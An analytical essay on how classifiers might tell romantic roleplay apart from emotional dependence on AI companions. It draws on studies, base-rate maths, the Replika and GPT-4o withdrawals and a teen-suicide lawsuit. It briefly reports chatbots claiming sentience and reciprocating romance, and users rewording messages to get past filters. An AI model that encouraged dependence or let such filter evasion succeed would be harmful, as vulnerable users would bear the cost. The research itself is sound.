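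A person can know that the AI is a program and still be emotionally dependent on it. Of the 52 people Chen and colleagues interviewed, 14 said they knew it was just a data-driven program.

The chatbot's messages are poor evidence about the user. In the 19 logs, after the user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within three messages and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. A transcript can therefore contain many expressions of devotion from the chatbot after little prompting, so a detector should give more weight to what the user wrote.

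### Signs that need more than one conversation

Some signs of dependence appear only across several conversations. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, and they chose to measure attachment and reliance partly because they could identify them that way. They acknowledge that some inferences, such as whether a user acted on the AI's advice, can require context from other conversations. Talking with the innkeeper could be a pleasant hobby for her whether she does it for one evening or two hundred, but her attempts to stop would be visible only in the longer record.

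Compulsive return is hard to detect in short chat histories. Nguyen and colleagues found it once in 114 transcripts, and the coders agreed less about it than about any other behaviour on the list. That doesn't mean it is rare. Among the 63 participants whose chats had usable timestamps, the median history covered 0.1 days, or less than three hours, and the median number of sessions was two. That is too short a period to show someone repeatedly trying and failing to quit.

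Even a longer record would need careful reading, because writers also come back every night. Frequent return is a stronger sign of dependence when the user has tried to stop or when other parts of their life are suffering. One poster in the study of teenagers kept choosing the chatbot over revising for upcoming exams. Another did well in several hard classes but spent them thinking about the chatbot, which wouldn't show up in the chat log or a school report.

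Saved relationship files are unusual because they can bring a long history into one conversation. A year of shared memories gives the model some evidence about that year, but a novelist with a long series may paste in just as many notes. Anniversaries can help distinguish the two. A writer can set a fictional anniversary whenever it suits the plot, but a user who comes back on the same date each year to celebrate with the AI is marking the relationship in their own life.

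How people try to preserve a character also helps distinguish fiction from dependence. One poster in the teenage study copied old conversations into another account to carry on with the same characters. Another said they could recreate a character on a different service, but it wouldn't feel like the same companion. A third used an AI coding tool to build a replacement platform because they couldn't bear to wait for access to return. Writers also back up their work and change software, but most would be satisfied with a good copy.

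Changes to a model are an unplanned test of this. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the standard menu, then brought it back for paying users after a backlash that included people attached to its personality. Posters in the study of teenagers described one update as an unwanted breakup and said their character was dead after another. One wanted the old character back, with its recognisable wording, emojis and excited punctuation.

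That last complaint could also come from a novelist, since writers care more than most people about wording and punctuation. Grief is better evidence of attachment than criticism of the new style. But models change only occasionally, and a user upset enough to leave won't be there to write about it. Collecting any of these long-term signs also means linking people's most intimate conversations over months, which seriously intrudes on their privacy.

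### How much a declared frame is worth

Fiction is easier to recognize when users say they are writing it, as they sometimes do. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) proposes that companion apps mark roleplay explicitly, with a prominent label, a character that looks different from the usual companion, and an exit button that stays on the screen. The aim is to stop users from transferring their attachment from the companion to the fictional character.

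A label like that would be good evidence that the user knew they were entering a story, but it couldn't guarantee that everything they wrote afterwards was part of it. The man who cancelled on his sister could turn on roleplay mode, give himself a different name and go on talking about his own evening.

Users may also have reasons to call something a story when it isn't. Some posters in the study of teenagers expected other people to look down on them for relying on a chatbot, and they could easily deflect that by saying "it's only roleplay." Character.AI users trade advice on rewording messages to get past the site's filters, so if fiction gets more freedom than ordinary conversation, some people will claim to be writing it. A user's statement that "this is real" isn't conclusive either, because a character could say it too.

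A user's stated purpose can also go out of date. A user who truthfully says in March that she is creating a character as an experiment may, by October, be asking that character whether to leave her real husband. An assistant that relied on her first message would still treat the question as part of the plot.

When a user says they are writing a story, that is still strong evidence that it is fiction, but much weaker evidence about whether they are dependent. Most people who say this are probably telling the truth. But the user who plays the innkeeper could truthfully say every night for seven months that Joss is made up and still be unable to sleep without him.

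## How existing classifiers handle fiction

Most researchers who measure attachment in chat logs exclude fiction first. That is sensible if they want to count attached users, since a character's plea isn't the novelist's own. But it leaves little evidence about whether a classifier, a program that labels messages or conversations, can tell romantic fiction from emotional dependence. Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users is an exception because it included roleplay, but they couldn't tell how much of the companionship in the chats was part of a story.

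Researchers have excluded fiction in four ways. The table shows how each would probably handle the novelist and the user who plays the innkeeper.

| Method | The novelist | The innkeeper's player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read every transcript and remove pure storytelling | Removed | Kept, because of her remark about work |
| Filter out content creation | Removed | Kept, as roleplay, companionship or both |
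| Tell the classifier to ignore a story the user wants help with | Kept, but the chapters don't count | Kept, and her lines as the innkeeper may count |
| Exempt roleplay from some scores | Kept, with little to score | Exempt from the reliance score but not the attachment score |

### Reading every transcript

Nguyen and colleagues used the most direct method. Their lead authors reviewed all 155 donated transcripts by hand and set aside 41 as pure storytelling.

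Human readers can take in a whole conversation, which should make them better than a filter at recognising a story. But they are slow, and using them means letting someone read people's intimate chats. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often two readers agreed about what was pure storytelling, though they do report agreement on the labels applied afterwards.

The rule left in a lot of fiction. Judging by the paper's short descriptions, 5 of the 12 transcripts with signs of harm included an imagined scene. One user shared fantasy scenarios with a chatbot called Hush, and another flirted with Gackt in roleplay while asking the chatbot about her boyfriend. The fictional breakup with Jennifer is the strangest inclusion, since the breakup was the main subject of the conversation. The readers may have seen something personal in it that the description leaves out.

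The rule may also have removed some dependent users. If the innkeeper's player had donated a chat from a night when she added nothing in brackets, it would have looked like pure storytelling, and the rule would have excluded her along with the people who were only having fun.

### Filtering out content creation

For its 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic used a model to narrow about 4.5 million Claude conversations to 131,484 that it called affective. These were personal exchanges in which people wanted things like advice, counselling, companionship or roleplay.

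Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) contains the study's classifier prompts. The researchers first asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, whether each conversation was primarily for "general content generation" rather than dialogue or advice. Their examples of content generation included cover letters, translations and non-interactive fictional stories. Their examples of other uses included interactive sexual roleplay and getting help with a letter to a friend. The researchers excluded a conversation if the model answered yes.

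They added this filter after finding many requests for adverts, sample reports and fiction in a pilot on a public collection of chats. They judged that these were mostly tasks and not emotional exchanges between a person and the model.

The same model then chose every label that applied to a conversation from a list that included counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, romantic roleplay, sexual roleplay and companionship. The researchers kept a roleplay conversation only if the user had sent at least four messages, because they wanted back-and-forth rather than a single request for a story. This test is rough, since a novelist can easily send four messages about one scene.

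This procedure sorts conversations by format. It excludes prose fiction but keeps roleplay, even though a roleplayer may mean the words no more than a novelist does. Because it excludes conversations that are "primarily" fiction, it would probably drop the whole conversation of a novelist who spends twenty messages on a chapter and two on their own divorce.

Anthropic checked whether its categories had missed emotionally significant conversations. In a sample of 116,015 conversations, 86% of the emotionally significant ones fell into at least one category. But the sample contained only conversations that had already passed the content filter, so the check couldn't detect emotional conversations that the filter had removed.

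The companionship label covers people who want friendship, relief from loneliness or emotional connection from the assistant "or a character played by the AI assistant", so both the innkeeper's player and the man who cancelled on his sister could receive it. That is reasonable for a study of why people talk to Claude, because some people do go to a character for comfort. But it means the number of companionship conversations doesn't measure how many users were attached to the assistant itself.

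To test the labels, three people first labelled 11 conversations and resolved their disagreements, then independently labelled a set of 100. Claude agreed with the human labels 93.9% of the time on content creation and 84.3% on the type of conversation.

These rates are encouraging for the study as a whole but are weak evidence about romance. Romantic and sexual roleplay together made up less than 0.1% of all conversations, so 100 conversations chosen at random would probably include none. The test conversations instead came from users who chose to share them through feedback or bug reports. Anthropic doesn't report how many involved roleplay, so a classifier could get every roleplay conversation wrong and still reach 84%.

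There is some evidence that the model mislabelled conversations. Most of those it labelled as romantic roleplay also received the advice label. Some of these may be real mixtures, such as a user rehearsing a first date. But Anthropic suspects that one group of supposed roleplay conversations, about navigating "romantic relationship dynamics", belonged under interpersonal advice. If so, the model mistook some real relationships for fiction, which could be a serious error in an assistant that is less cautious when it detects fiction.

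Anthropic left roleplay out of the rest of its analysis because there was so little of it. Its findings about how users' mood changed during a conversation therefore don't cover romantic scenes.

### Telling the classifier to ignore the story

A gentler approach is to keep the conversation and ignore only the fiction in it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, does this with EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 classifiers. Each classifier is a question put to a language model.

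Five of the questions concern a whole conversation and cover loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. A yes to one of these leads to narrower questions from a set of 20, such as whether the user prefers the chatbot to humans for emotional discussions, or whether the chatbot has used a pet name like "honey".

Every classifier prompt includes an instruction that if the user wants help writing a fictional story, "the story itself should not be considered in your classification". A similar instruction covers prompts for images. Excluding only the story is more precise than dropping the whole conversation, because the model can still consider what a novelist writes about their own life between drafts.

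How a classifier should handle roleplay is less clear. The innkeeper's player is taking part in a story, not asking for help with one. A model might still apply the instruction to her, or it might read the instruction literally and count every "stay with me". The question about pet names has the same problem, since Joss could call the innkeeper "honey" in any scene without revealing much about the player.

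The instruction appears in the template for the first version of EmoClassifiers, which Phang and colleagues used for most of their results. They later built EmoClassifiersV2, with 53 classifiers, but their paper doesn't include a template for it, so we can't tell from the paper alone whether they kept the instruction.

The researchers checked each classifier against a small internal set of examples and give no accuracy figures. The results correlated with users' survey answers, and the researchers present the classifiers as a source of descriptive statistics, not as precise judgements about individual conversations. That is a fair standard for research on a whole platform, but an assistant deciding how to answer one person would need a higher one.

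The main analysis of ChatGPT users also relied on transcripts of spoken conversations, which would have lacked some of the best signs of fiction, such as asterisks and bracketed asides.

Long conversations are also more likely to be marked by mistake. When the researchers asked the narrower questions about each message, one positive message was enough to mark the whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly mark about 10% of conversations with 10 messages and 87% of those with 200. Stories can run long, so this matters more for roleplay than for short exchanges such as recipe requests.

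Phang and colleagues tried a correction. If a conversation has $N$ messages and the classifier flags $m$ of them, they calculate how likely it is that $K$ messages picked at random would include at least one flagged message:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}$$

If two of 200 messages are flagged and the sample size is 10, the correction lowers the score from 1 to about 0.1. It made little difference to the overall pattern in the data, and most of the reported scores are uncorrected.

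The correction would deal with stray errors in a long roleplay. It wouldn't do much if the model had misclassified the whole story as real life, because the model would then flag message after message. With 100 of 200 messages flagged, the corrected score is still above 0.99.

### Exempting roleplay from some scores

Sharma and colleagues had a model score each Claude conversation in their study from none to severe on several scales. They wrote a separate guide for each scale, and the guides treat roleplay differently.

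One scale measures reality distortion, the potential for a conversation to leave someone with false beliefs. It reportedly excludes roleplay that the user enters knowingly. That makes sense for beliefs, because a user who knows the story is fiction hasn't been misled about it. But the classifier still has to infer from the text whether the user knows, which is often the hard part.

The guide for reliance and dependency has a broader exemption. It lists "role-play or fiction scenarios" among the things that are not dependency, with no condition about what the user knows. The same guide treats the phrase "only thing that helps" as a sign of moderate dependency. The innkeeper's player says her scenes with Joss are the only thing that gets her to sleep, so both instructions apply to her, and they conflict. Her score could depend on which one the model gives more weight.

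The exemption was probably meant for lines such as "I can't live without you" when a character speaks them. Exempting only those lines, and still counting what the user says about their own life, would be safer. If the whole scenario is exempt, a user who depends on the story could score zero.

The best part of that guide is the question "What happens when the AI is unavailable?", which the researchers call critical. It works equally well for a novelist, a roleplayer and a man who cancels plans with his sister. But users rarely volunteer the answer, and the model had only one conversation in which to find it.

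The attachment guide has no general exemption for roleplay. Sharma and colleagues told the model to look at the user's stance towards the AI itself, not the topic of conversation. They added that creative collaboration isn't automatically a sign of moderate attachment, and that needing the AI's help to finish a creative project isn't severe attachment.

Other instructions in the guide could lead a model to flag people who write fiction. The guide counts declarations of love towards severe attachment, along with using memory logs, character sheets and relationship histories to keep a persona going between sessions. The artist who wrote the character sheet for the robot NOMAD ZERO has at least one of these files. The guide mentions them together with treating the AI as having a real, lasting identity and with deep distress when a session resets, so a careful model would presumably not flag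 the artist, though a less careful one might do so because of the character sheet alone.

Two of the guide's examples illustrate the distinction more clearly than its rules do. In one, a severely attached user says they are in love with the AI and don't mean it playfully. In the other, a moderately attached user keeps wondering what the AI would think of the direction of their novel, and also wants its verdict on a tough conversation with their sister. The evidence of attachment in this second example is that the AI's approval has started to matter more than feedback from friends. The novel doesn't count for or against it.

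The guide for authority projection, which means treating the AI as a superior, doesn't exempt roleplay either. It excludes ordinary prompts such as "you are an expert lawyer" and romance without deference. But it lists calling the AI "master", calling oneself its servant and asking for its blessing as signs of the severe level, and someone playing a servant in a costume drama could do all three.

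Sharma and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority, and say they don't want to pathologise them. Their scoring guide can't easily allow for such relationships in roleplay, because it relies on explicit hierarchical language, which roleplay can contain plenty of. Even clear instructions in the guide don't always work. A conversation is supposed to score zero if the user is in charge, but as we saw, the classifier still flagged some users who had made the AI call them master.

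Roleplay can also have a practical purpose. One harmless example in the guide for value judgements is a user who has the AI play their boss so that they can practise a difficult conversation. Neither "fiction" nor "not fiction" describes this very well, because the exchange is pretend but the boss is real. The researchers could still score it sensibly because they looked at what the user was using the roleplay for.

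### How well the detectors worked

Nguyen and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether models can find signs of overreliance. They built 14 detectors, one for each behaviour on their list. Each detector is a prompt that defines the behaviour, explains how it differs from similar ones, and gives rules for deciding whether it is present. The model receives one marked message, with up to five messages before it and up to five after, and answers yes or no.

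The study used three open models (Gemma 4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 4.7) that could run on the researchers' own systems, which kept the transcripts private. Each model was tested with and without explicit reasoning, and with either no worked examples or seven, chosen in one of two ways. The study also tested a majority vote among the three models. Counting the vote as a fourth classifier, this makes 24 combinations for each behaviour.

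The main measure is F1, which combines two others. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really show the behaviour. Recall is the share of messages with the behaviour that the detector flags. The formula is

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The researchers included four messages without the behaviour for every message with it, so a detector that flagged everything would have perfect recall and an F1 of only 0.33.

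They called a detector satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 and the average of its F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers was at least 0.80. By that standard, at least one combination worked for 12 of the 14 behaviours. These are some of the best results:

| Behaviour by the user | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls the AI uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.957 |
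| Gives it authority over feelings or important judgements | 1.000 | 0.871 | 0.931 |
| Shares their private life | 0.794 | 0.910 | 0.848 |
| Relies on it for comfort or closeness | 0.793 | 0.775 | 0.784 |
| Gets upset when it departs from its expected role | 0.944 | 0.654 | 0.773 |
| Treats it as a genuine companion | 0.626 | 0.791 | 0.700 |
| Keeps returning after trying to stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are probably optimistic, because each is the best of 24 attempts on the same data, and some attempts would have done well by luck. The researchers also warn that false alarms would make up a larger share of flagged messages in ordinary use, where these behaviours are much rarer than one message in five.

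The F1 score of 0.957 for claims of exclusivity is based on very little data. All but one of the 24 recall figures for that behaviour are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that the test included only about 12 positive messages and that the best detector found 11 of them. If it had missed one more, its F1 would have fallen to 0.909. All the examples came from five transcripts.

The result suggests that a model can recognise a sentence like "nobody understands me the way you do", but that was probably never the difficult part. We still need to know whether the detector would wrongly flag the same sentence in a love story.

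### The weakest score matters most

Treating the AI as a genuine companion is the only one of the 14 behaviours whose definition excludes roleplay. To detect it, a model has to distinguish sincere affection from "clearly bounded roleplay", and a general assistant faces a similar problem. The detectors did worse on this behaviour than on any other except two very rare ones, which they never detected.

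Only one of the 24 combinations met the standard, and it did so narrowly. In a test with 100 messages that showed the behaviour and 400 that didn't, a detector with that score would find 79 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 47 of the 400.

The models also applied the same definition very differently. With no worked examples or explicit reasoning, Gemma found 75% of the positive messages, while Kimi found 31%. Gemma's best score fell slightly, from 0.700 to 0.689, when it reasoned before answering.

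The human coders didn't find this behaviour unusually difficult. Their agreement on it before discussion was 0.725, about the same as the median for all 14. One possible explanation is that the coders read each transcript from the beginning, while the models saw at most ten surrounding messages. A coder would remember that the user had set up a spy story forty messages earlier, but a model that saw only the nearby messages might mistake the affection for real feeling.

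If that is right, a detector that reads the whole conversation should do better. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this. A live assistant would usually have the earlier messages, but not the five later ones these models were given. Those may have helped, since people sometimes make clear only afterwards that they were joking.

The low score might have little to do with fiction, since this behaviour is also easy to confuse with ordinary social language. Nguyen and colleagues don't separate the detector's mistakes into misread roleplay, misread politeness and other errors, so we can't judge from the 0.700 score how well a model recognises roleplay.

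These results also don't measure accuracy on conversations that mix fiction with real feelings. The researchers removed the pure stories before testing, so we don't know how often the detectors would flag a novelist's dialogue. Some mixed conversations stayed in, but the scores combine them with all the others. The coders also labelled what users did without recording which lines belonged to a story. For the innkeeper's player, the test would have had no label for whether "don't leave me tonight" was hers or the innkeeper's.

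Anthropic's agreement rates have a similar gap, because its raters sorted whole conversations into types and didn't judge how sincere each line was. Newer models would probably pick up clues in a text better than Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is hard to say how much better they would do on mixed conversations until people have labelled both the fiction and the dependence in a set of them.

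## How often a detector would be wrong, and what each mistake costs

A detector can flag someone who is only writing a love story (a false positive), or it can miss someone who is emotionally dependent on the assistant. How often it makes each mistake depends partly on its accuracy and partly on how common dependence is in the conversations it screens (the base rate). If dependence is rare, even a fairly good detector can be wrong in most of the cases it flags.

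### How rarity changes the numbers

The best detector for "treats the AI as a genuine companion" had precision and recall of about 0.70 on a test where about one case in five was positive. With exactly those figures, 1,000 cases would include 200 positives, and the detector would find 140 of them. Those 140 would be 70% of its flags, so it would also flag 60 of the 800 negative cases, a false-positive rate of 7.5%.

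If the recall $r$ and the false-positive rate $f$ stay the same while the base rate $b$ changes, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

Human coders in the study by Nguyen and colleagues applied the companion label to 457 of 12,726 user turns (3.6%). On the full set, our detector would find about 320 of the 457 and wrongly flag about 920 others, so only 26% of its flags would be right.

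Attachment is much rarer on a general assistant. The usual figure for Claude, from the study by Sharma and colleagues, is 1 in 1,200 conversations. In 1.2 million conversations, the detector would find 700 of the 1,000 real cases and wrongly flag almost 90,000 other conversations, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

That figure covers only severe attachment, which the study describes as an identity enmeshed with the AI. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, moderate attachment appears in about 1 in 450 to 500 conversations and mild attachment in about 1 in 150. Mild attachment is little more than a pleasant routine, so a detector has no reason to flag it. Moderate and severe cases together have a base rate of about 1 in 340 conversations.

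| What counts as a positive | Base rate | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test with one positive in five | 20% | 70% |
| Turns coded "genuine companion" | 3.6% | 26% |
| Claude conversations with moderate or severe attachment | about 1 in 340 | 3% |
| Claude conversations with severe attachment | 1 in 1,200 | 0.8% |
| Claude conversations with severe reliance | 1 in 2,500 | 0.4% |

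The last three rows are rough estimates, because they apply an error rate for single messages to whole conversations. The 7.5% itself could be too high, because half of the negative examples in Nguyen and colleagues' test showed some other sign of overreliance, which makes them harder to classify than a typical recipe request. But the error rate on love scenes could be much higher than 7.5%, because the researchers had already removed the pure stories from the test.

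The figure of 1 in 1,200 is a classifier's estimate. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's. On the four-level scale, a moderate case that the classifier rated severe would count as agreement. If the classifier wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 1,200 as severe, those errors alone could produce the whole figure. Severe romantic attachment must also be rarer than severe attachment in general. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, a news report on the study, attached users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist, with romantic partner second.

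### Narrowing the search

A detector could check only companionship and roleplay conversations, which together made up less than 0.5% of Claude conversations in Anthropic's 2025 study. If every severely attached user were in that group, they would make up at least a sixth of it, and about 65% of our detector's flags would be right. But narrowing the search also removes the conversations that are easy to rule out, and much of what remained would come from the innkeeper's player and people like her. If the false-positive rate in that group rose to 30%, only about a third of the flags would be right.

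The result also depends on how many people are writing romance, and estimates vary widely. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT logs in which sexual roleplay was the second most common use, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures. If companionship and roleplay made up 10% of conversations, severely attached users would account for about 1 in 120 of those conversations. Even with a false-positive rate of 7.5%, only about 7% of flags would be correct.

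Another option is to wait for more evidence about the same person. Each flag multiplies the odds that a user is a real case by 0.70/0.075, or about 9.3. One flag raises the probability from 1 in 1,200 to 0.8%, two raise it to 7%, and three to 40%.

This works only if the detector's mistakes are independent, and they often won't be. A detector that mistakes Joss's attic for real life on Monday will probably do the same on Tuesday. Three different signs, such as a cancelled visit, a failed attempt to stop and panic over a lost chat, would be much better evidence than three declarations of love. Anthropic says its current safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, so they may miss patterns that build up over time.

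### When stepping in is worth it

Let $q$ be the probability that a user is dependent, given everything the assistant has seen. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of leaving a dependent user alone and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of intervening with a user who is not dependent. Assume for now that intervening prevents the whole cost of a miss.

Doing nothing then has an expected cost of $q\,C_{\text{miss}}$, while intervening has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_{\text{false}}$. Intervening is better when the second is smaller, which happens when

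$$q > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Suppose missing a case of dependence does 9 units of harm. A check-in, meaning a short question outside the story about how the user sees the conversation or how they are doing, might do a novelist 1 unit of harm. A check-in is worthwhile when the probability of dependence is above 1/(1+9), or 10%. Refusing to continue the romance might do the novelist 9 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 9/(9+9), or 50%.

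A flag that is right 26% of the time justifies a check-in but not a refusal. A flag that is right 0.8% of the time justifies neither, since about 128 people would be asked unnecessarily for each person who needed it. The check-in would be worthwhile only if missing someone who needed it did more than 128 times as much harm as asking someone who didn't. That could be true of a miss that ends in a death, but very few misses end that way.

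The assumption that intervening solves the problem is generous. If it prevents only a third of the cost of a miss, the threshold rises to 25% for a check-in and 75% for a refusal. An intervention can also hurt the dependent user. If it prevents a fraction $e$ of the cost of a miss but does harm $h$ of its own, the threshold becomes

$$q > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + e\,C_{\text{miss}} - h}$$

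When $h$ is larger than $e\,C_{\text{miss}}$, refusing makes things worse even if the assistant is certain that the user is dependent. The values 1 and 9 are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, but there is some evidence about how much an abrupt interruption can hurt.

### Replika in 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues recount in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) that companions that used to join in now replied "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why this had happened or how long it would last. Many described heartbreak or sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links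 to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

De Freitas and colleagues compared forum posts from before and after the change and found signs of mourning and worsening mental health. Upset users are more likely to post, so we can't infer from the posts how many of Replika's users felt that way. In a separate survey of 101 people from Replika forums, participants felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

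The researchers attribute this to users feeling that the original companion was gone. They expected a similar effect if a companion only turned colder, which matters for an assistant that might drop a character's voice mid-scene.

The interruption seems to have deepened some people's feelings. *What It's Like To Date An AI Chatbot* (Mendelson, 2025) describes a survey of 29 people who used Replika's romantic setting. One said losing the chatbot was among the most heartbreaking times of their life. Others embraced their love for it more during the ban, which made them realise how real their feelings were. A refusal meant to weaken someone's attachment could therefore strengthen it.

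The ban also treated very different users alike. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man named Butterworth who had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose. It sent him lines such as "I kiss you passionately", which could come from any roleplay, but the app also listed the two as married. Lily Rose began to rebuff him in February, and the ban would have had the same effect on someone writing the same scene for fun.

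Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, defended the change. The Decoder reported that Kuyda didn't think the company could yet make the app both unfiltered and "really safe for everyone". Users replied that Replika's advertising had attracted them by promising erotic chat.

### The loss of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, restored it after a backlash in August 2025, and then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, mostly from people who objected to the model's removal.

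Some of them were grieving. One user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) mourned an "emotional support cryptid" called Hugh and wished they had been able to say goodbye. A Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning. But another commenter in the same paper mainly complained that the new model reasoned poorly and contradicted itself, which would bother our novelist too. Wu also found that people's reasons included the value of a long relationship and doubts about whether the replacement was adequate.

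A less famous change is closer to what a detector might do. In late September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, regardless of which model the user had chosen. If that happened to the innkeeper's player, Joss might start talking like someone else in the middle of a scene, and the player wouldn't know why.

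A company can needlessly add to the hurt. OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch, and a member of the company's technical staff later posted that he hoped the model would die soon.

Replika and OpenAI changed whole products, so these episodes aren't examples of detector mistakes. The most distressed users also seem to have been the attached ones. Their reactions are therefore better evidence about $h$, the harm an intervention does to a dependent user, than about $C_{\text{false}}$, the cost of bothering someone who is fine.

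### What writers lose

There is much less evidence about the writers of romance and sexual fiction who would make up many of the false positives. Some Replika users presumably just enjoyed the erotic stories, and they lost a feature they had paid $19.99 a month for, or up to $299.99 for life. Long-time users told Mendelson's sources that the feature was more "vanilla" when it came back. Grieving users are easier to find in the research than disappointed readers, so we know little about how many of these readers there were.

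A check-in would probably irritate the novelist briefly. A refusal could do much more harm, since a romance chapter may not work without its love scene, and she might have to rewrite it or explain the whole book to another assistant. The innkeeper's player would find it harder to switch assistants, because she would have to bring seven months of story with her. Either of them might feel insulted if an assistant treated her writing as a symptom of dependence.

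Repeated mistakes could also make detection harder. If users learn that mentioning a bad day at work leads to questions about their welfare, they may stop adding remarks in brackets, which are some of the best evidence a detector has.

### What a miss can cost

The best-known allegations about a missed case of emotional dependence come from *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. A 2025 order by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida sets out her allegations.

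According to the complaint, Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14, and mostly talked with characters from *Game of Thrones*. He used personas with names such as Jaeden Targaryen and exchanged declarations of love in character. He also wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the character Daenerys and felt he had fallen in love with her. He withdrew from his family and left the basketball team. In his last messages he promised Daenerys he would come home to her, and the character asked him to do so as soon as possible. He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

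If those allegations are accurate, this was both roleplay and dependence. "Come home" is an ordinary line in a love story. In an earlier message, he told the character that his world was cruel and that he was meaningless in it, but that he would keep living to get back to her. A classifier that exempted fiction might have ignored all of this. No detector would have had access to the strongest evidence, which was in his journal and at home.

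According to the complaint, his therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. This supports detection, because the chat log contained information that the people trying to help him lacked. But his parents had already found him a therapist and taken away his phone, so it's hard to assume that any one intervention would have prevented his death.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In May 2025 the judge accepted them as true only to decide whether the case could continue, and let most of the claims go ahead. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protected them and that Character.AI wasn't a product under product liability law.

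The parties then agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filings contain no admission of liability and that the companies didn't disclose the terms. A statement quoted by Legal Newsline describes a "settlement in principle" that also covers other families' claims. In late February, Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* still listed the settlement as pending, with lawyers disputing the fees.

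We can't estimate the average harm of a miss from a single case. Most missed users probably lose sleep, time or friendships, and some lose nothing they care about. Still, a small chance of a death can dominate the calculation and make intervening with everyone seem justified, though that could also cause harm. When Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats, the families' own lawyers raised concerns about how suddenly losing access would affect young people who had become dependent.

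### Who pays for each mistake

False positives would slightly harm many people, most of them not in crisis, while misses would seriously harm a few users and their families. A company may lose subscribers if it interrupts too often, or face a lawsuit if it misses someone, but wasting a novelist's evening doesn't directly cost the company money. After a case like Garcia, a company might therefore refuse romance more often than would be best for its users.

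User ratings wouldn't be enough to set the threshold. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A dependent user could also give a helpful check-in the same low rating that a novelist might give an unhelpful one.

Either mistake can hurt isolated people. One participant in Nguyen and colleagues' study told her AI partner, Alaric, that it had saved her and helped keep her alive. She also felt guilty for not spending more time with it. Not intervening might let that guilt take up more of her life, but a sudden refusal could take away something she believed was keeping her alive. Another participant said she was sad to be venting to an AI because it felt as though she had no one else. Telling someone in her position to talk to a friend wouldn't replace what a refusal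 took away.

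## The privacy cost of inferring attachment

A label such as "emotionally dependent" reveals a lot about a person. Suppose a company gives the innkeeper's player this label and notes that she uses romantic scenes to get to sleep. Anyone who opens the file can guess that she is lonely and that work is going badly, without reading the story. Other labels could reveal someone's depression, their sexuality or the state of their marriage. If a man who has told nobody that he is gay plays love scenes only with male characters, a record of his "attachment to a male persona" would out him.

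The files would also contain claims about people who never used the chatbot. For example, the man who told his Replika that his wife was cheating on him made an accusation about her that may or may not be true. Nguyen and colleagues had permission to publish excerpts from the chats that users donated, but they referred to participants only by identifiers and lightly paraphrased the quotes. Those precautions also make the wife harder to trace, but nobody asked for her consent to be in a study.

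A wrong label can do as much damage as a right one. If the novelist writes a romance between two men, a crude classifier might record an inference about the novelist's own sexuality. At the error rates we estimated earlier for severe attachment on Claude, a company that kept every flag would store well over a hundred false statements about people's emotional lives for each true one. Most of the people wrongly flagged would never find out, so they couldn't ask for a correction.

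### Four designs

The privacy cost depends largely on what remains after the conversation ends. Here are four possible designs, from least to most intrusive.

| Design | What the company stores | Who could see it | Signs it can use | Signs it loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model judges within one conversation | Nothing beyond the chat itself | Nobody new | Everything in that chat, including remarks outside the story | Nightly return, failed attempts to stop |
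| The user declares a mode | A setting | The user and the company | The user's own account of what they are doing | Whatever the user doesn't notice or admit |
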